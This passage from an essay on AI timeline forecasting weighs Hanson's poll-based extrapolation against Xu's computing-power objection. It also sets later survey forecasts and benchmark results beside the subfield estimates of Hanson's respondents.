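In the 20 years before Hanson's poll, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. Two trends explain most of this growth. The price of a given amount of computation fell by 90 percent about every 7.7 years, and the world economy grew by about 3.5 percent a year, which left more money to spend on computers. Together, these trends multiply computing power by about 800 every 20 years.

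Xu extended both trends by 372 years, the median for Hanson's poll. Economic growth would multiply the budget for the largest training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, by about 10⁵. Falling prices would multiply the computation each dollar buys by about 10⁴⁸, so the total would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³. Xu started from GPT-3, which needed about 10²³ operations, so the largest run at the end of the period would use about 10⁷⁶.

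| Implied time from 2020 | Respondents | Increase in computing power | Operations in the largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 years | Hanson's poll | 10⁵³ times | 10⁷⁶ |
| 142 years | 2016 survey, 20 years or more in the area | 10²⁰ times | 10⁴³ |
| 36 years | 2016 survey, everyone | 10⁵ times | 10²⁸ |

Xu gives the results in the first two rows, and the third row comes from applying the same trends to the full sample's median. All three leave out the growth in companies' AI spending as a share of the economy, and including it would make the numbers larger.

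10⁷⁶ operations is far more computation than evolution needed to produce human intelligence. It is also far more than conventional computers could have done with all the energy that has ever reached Earth, given the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Xu knew that no one could build a machine to perform that many operations. He argued that because evolution produced human intelligence with far fewer, an estimate that implies a need for 10⁷⁶ must be wrong somewhere.

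The veterans' figure of 10⁴³ is less absurd, but Xu still considered it extremely high. It is comparable to the computation evolution used, although human designers should be able to work much more efficiently.

### Why the last part might go quickly

Xu thought the mistake was to assume that a respondent's percentage rises by the same amount each year. He gave the example of a $1 investment that grows by 10 percent a year, which takes 217 years to reach $1 billion and only 24 more to reach $10 billion. An investor who counted $1 billion as a tenth of the way to $10 billion, and assumed a constant rate of progress, would expect to need 2,174 years in total instead of 241.

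The investor could instead count each tenfold increase as an equal step. Going from $1 to $10 billion takes ten such steps, so when the investor reaches $10, after 24 years, they are a tenth of the way there. Multiplying 24 years by ten gives the right answer. Constant-rate extrapolation therefore works if the percentages are on a scale that rises steadily while resources grow exponentially, and fails badly otherwise.

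Nobody knows which kind of scale AI researchers have in mind. Hanson's early respondents mostly noticed no acceleration, even though computing power had grown a thousandfold, which suggests they were counting something like equal steps. If so, Hanson was right to extrapolate in a straight line, at least while resources kept growing at the same pace. But a field that covered 5 percent of the distance per thousandfold increase would then need 20 such increases, or 10⁶⁰ times its original computing power. Either the respondents greatly overestimated the remaining distance, or their percentages would start to rise faster later.

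Xu favored the second possibility and supported it by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's, yet people can do vastly more. Chimpanzees appeared more than 99 percent of the way through the time evolution took to produce humans, but researchers would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90 percent of the way to human level, which would mean that most of the progress comes near the end.

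This is a reasonable argument for expecting acceleration, but it does not give a date. It depends on a single evolutionary history, and researchers may not rate software as they would an ape. But it does give a reason to expect the exponential growth that Grace suggested in 2015 as one way to reconcile the two kinds of answer.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that computing power may not be what limits progress in AI. Researchers who do not know how to build human-level AI might fail even with unlimited computing power. In that case, the figure of 10⁷⁶ only describes how much computing power would be available when someone worked out how to build it.

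Hanson cannot easily make this reply, because he has promoted the view that better hardware drives most progress in algorithms. In his account, researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas but lack the computers to explore them. If he is right, a huge increase in computing power should bring a huge number of new methods.

When Hanson discussed how AI would develop after the arrival of ems, he converted his estimate from years into doublings of the world economy. The economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries contain 20 doublings. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. This calculation assumes constant progress per doubling, so the two to four centuries apply only if the economy keeps growing at its present speed.

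This version of the assumption makes more sense, since research depends on people and equipment rather than on the passage of time. But it doesn't answer Xu's objection. If computing keeps getting cheaper as the economy grows, as it has in the past, Hanson's 20 doublings still involve an astronomical increase in computing power. If computing stops getting cheaper at physical limits, there is little reason to expect each doubling to bring as much progress as before. In either case, a constant rate over several centuries is hard to defend.

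The objection applies much less to the full sample's median of 36 years from 2020, because a training run of 10²⁸ operations is not absurd. Xu's concern about estimates of a few decades was instead that companies had been increasing the computing power of their largest models about tenfold a year, mainly by spending more, and could not keep that up for 30 years. Slower growth in spending would make the extrapolated dates too early, but Xu also expected progress to accelerate near human level, which would make them too late. He did not say exactly how the two effects would balance.

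### The polled subfields since 2012

Hanson's respondents also made implicit predictions that people can start to check. At a constant rate, a field that covers 5 percent of the distance in 20 years should have gained about 3.5 percentage points between 2012 and 2026. The table shows the same calculation for four of the answers Hanson collected. The last column counts from 20 years before each answer.

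| Area | Respondent and year | Covered in 20 years | Further gain by 2026 at the same rate | Total by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 3.5 points | 8.5% |
| Natural language processing | Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 13 points | 33% |
| Language | Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 5 points | 15% |
| Robotic grasping | Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Under 0.6 points | Under 1.6% |

The figures for language look much too low. In 2014, Peter Norvig told Hanson that deeper question answering still had a long way to go, but people now use chatbots for it every day. Language models also carry out long pieces of work from written instructions. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human effort, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters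 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the best result in May 2026 at 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from 1.5 hours when its survey launched on April 20. Kautz had noticed that progress on language was speeding up, so he might not have endorsed the 15 percent that a constant rate implies.

For analogical reasoning, the evidence is less direct. Mathematicians often solve a problem by seeing that it resembles one in another field, so AI's success in mathematics may be evidence of progress in analogy. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematical institute offered a million dollars each, although formal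 validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A system only 8.5 percent of the way to human-level analogy probably could not do this. But a computer can also make up for weak analogies by searching through far more possibilities than a person can.

Dollar's answer about robotic grasping may have held up better. The gains Todd describes are almost all in work done on a computer, and software that can prove a theorem can't necessarily pick up an unfamiliar object. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected robots to be able to fold laundry within ten years, but to wire a house considerably later. These are forecasts, and folding laundry is only one part of what human hands can do.

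None of these results can be converted into a respondent's percentage. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that can be scored automatically, while Mitchell and Dollar were judging the distance to everything people do in their areas. A high score may also mean only that the benchmark has become too easy. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson recalled that researchers in the 1960s had expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything.

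Benchmark percentages have the same problem that Xu found in Hanson's. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but later realized that he had misread the early scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, and Todd had treated it more like one from 10 to 12. His mistake fits Xu's view that progress can look slow until shortly before the end, though this example comes from tests with a fixed set of questions. The only way to learn how far Hanson's respondents think their fields have come is to ask them again, with human level defined as they understood it the first time.

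More direct evidence suggests that the rate has changed at one leading company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Xu's calculation considers only how much computing power researchers have, so it leaves out this effect, which could speed up progress even if spending stopped growing. METR's estimate of the speedup is rough, but it would have to be badly wrong to be compatible with a constant rate.

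### How direct forecasts have moved

Direct forecasts of HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2061. For the 2022 survey, Grace (2022) reported a date of 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which she and her colleagues later revised to 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047.

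People who think progress is going as planned would keep forecasting about the same date. By the researchers' own forecasts, HLMI got seven or eight years closer in the six years from 2016 to 2022, then 14 years closer in the next year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also added researchers from four more publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were similar to the rest, so the wider sample probably does not explain the change.

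The wording of the question still affects these dates about as much as a year of news does. In 2023, people asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. Both forecasts were shorter than the combined forecast from 2022. Forecasts for full automation of labor were less stable, moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023.

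Forecasts for particular tasks do not show the same trend. Of the 18 tasks that the survey had covered since 2016, researchers in 2023 gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. For some tasks, the later dates may mean that AI had progressed more slowly than researchers expected. But the surveys kept including every task whether or not AI could already do it, and researchers in 2023 couldn't forecast a date before 2023. A task that AI had mastered on schedule in 2020 could therefore still seem delayed.

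A single year also doesn't show how uncertain the researchers are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead. It pools the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations and gets a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. The shift from 2060 to 2047 is small compared with that range.

The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts sums up their view of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in less than two years. That forecast was apparently too pessimistic by nearly three decades, although Hanson considered researchers too optimistic when they named dates.

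Todd found the same pattern in most of the forecasts he scored over 18 months. AI experts were too cautious, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were more cautious still. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a slight margin. This does not show that the dates for HLMI are also too late, because the forecasts Todd could score were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, while HLMI includes physical work and every task that no one has thought to test.

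Panelists in the most recent large panel gave dates similar to those in the 2023 survey, but for a different milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. HLMI is more demanding in most respects, since it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

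The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of reaching this milestone before 2100. If it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are not directly comparable with the surveys', which include the possibility that HLMI never arrives. If the experts' medians describe a single forecast, the chance of having reached the milestone passes 50 percent around 2057. So this panel was more cautious than the researchers of 2023, even though its milestone was easier in most ways. The panel also expected the best METR result at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours, but before the survey closed, a model had already passed the three-hour mark.

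### Hanson's reasons for keeping his long dates

In September 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He based this partly on his poll and partly on a general claim that innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that it comes mostly from many small improvements and only occasionally from a large one. He said that the most cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives likewise rose fairly smoothly from about 1800.

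The lumpiness of progress determines how likely human-level AI is to arrive surprisingly early. If it depended on a single discovery that would take 200 years on average, there would be a half percent chance of someone making that discovery next year. If it depended on thousands of small steps instead, it would take close to 200 years, perhaps 10 percent more or less, and a field that had taken decades to get halfway would be unlikely to finish in the next five years.

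But this argument shows only that progress is likely to be smooth, and smooth progress can still accelerate. The investment in Xu's example grows without jumps, yet it covers the last nine-tenths of the distance in a tenth of the time. Hanson needs a further reason to think the small improvements will keep arriving at the same rate.

Hanson argued from the history of AI. The field had gone through several earlier booms, and each time people pointed to demonstrations of things that computers had never done before. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was an unusually large step, but he did not think it was out of line with the previous 70 years, and he saw no sign that the current boom was different. This was a fair reading in 2019. It is harder to maintain after a year in which AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, since the earlier booms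 produced nothing comparable.

Hanson also thinks intelligence consists of a large number of specialized tools, so no single insight will supply most of it. He cited research suggesting that human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than a fundamentally new design. But this evidence also supports Xu's side, because if a few modest improvements separate people from apes, the last part of the distance to human level may take much less work than the first.

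The median date Hanson later gave, 2150, is earlier than his poll implies but far later than the researchers' own forecasts. In the 2019 interview, he said some evidence could change his view of intelligence, for example single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence of important design differences between human and other primate brains. He also wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of AI progress. His position has held up better on that measure than on benchmarks. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, writes that it had not had large effects on employment or economic output by October 2026.
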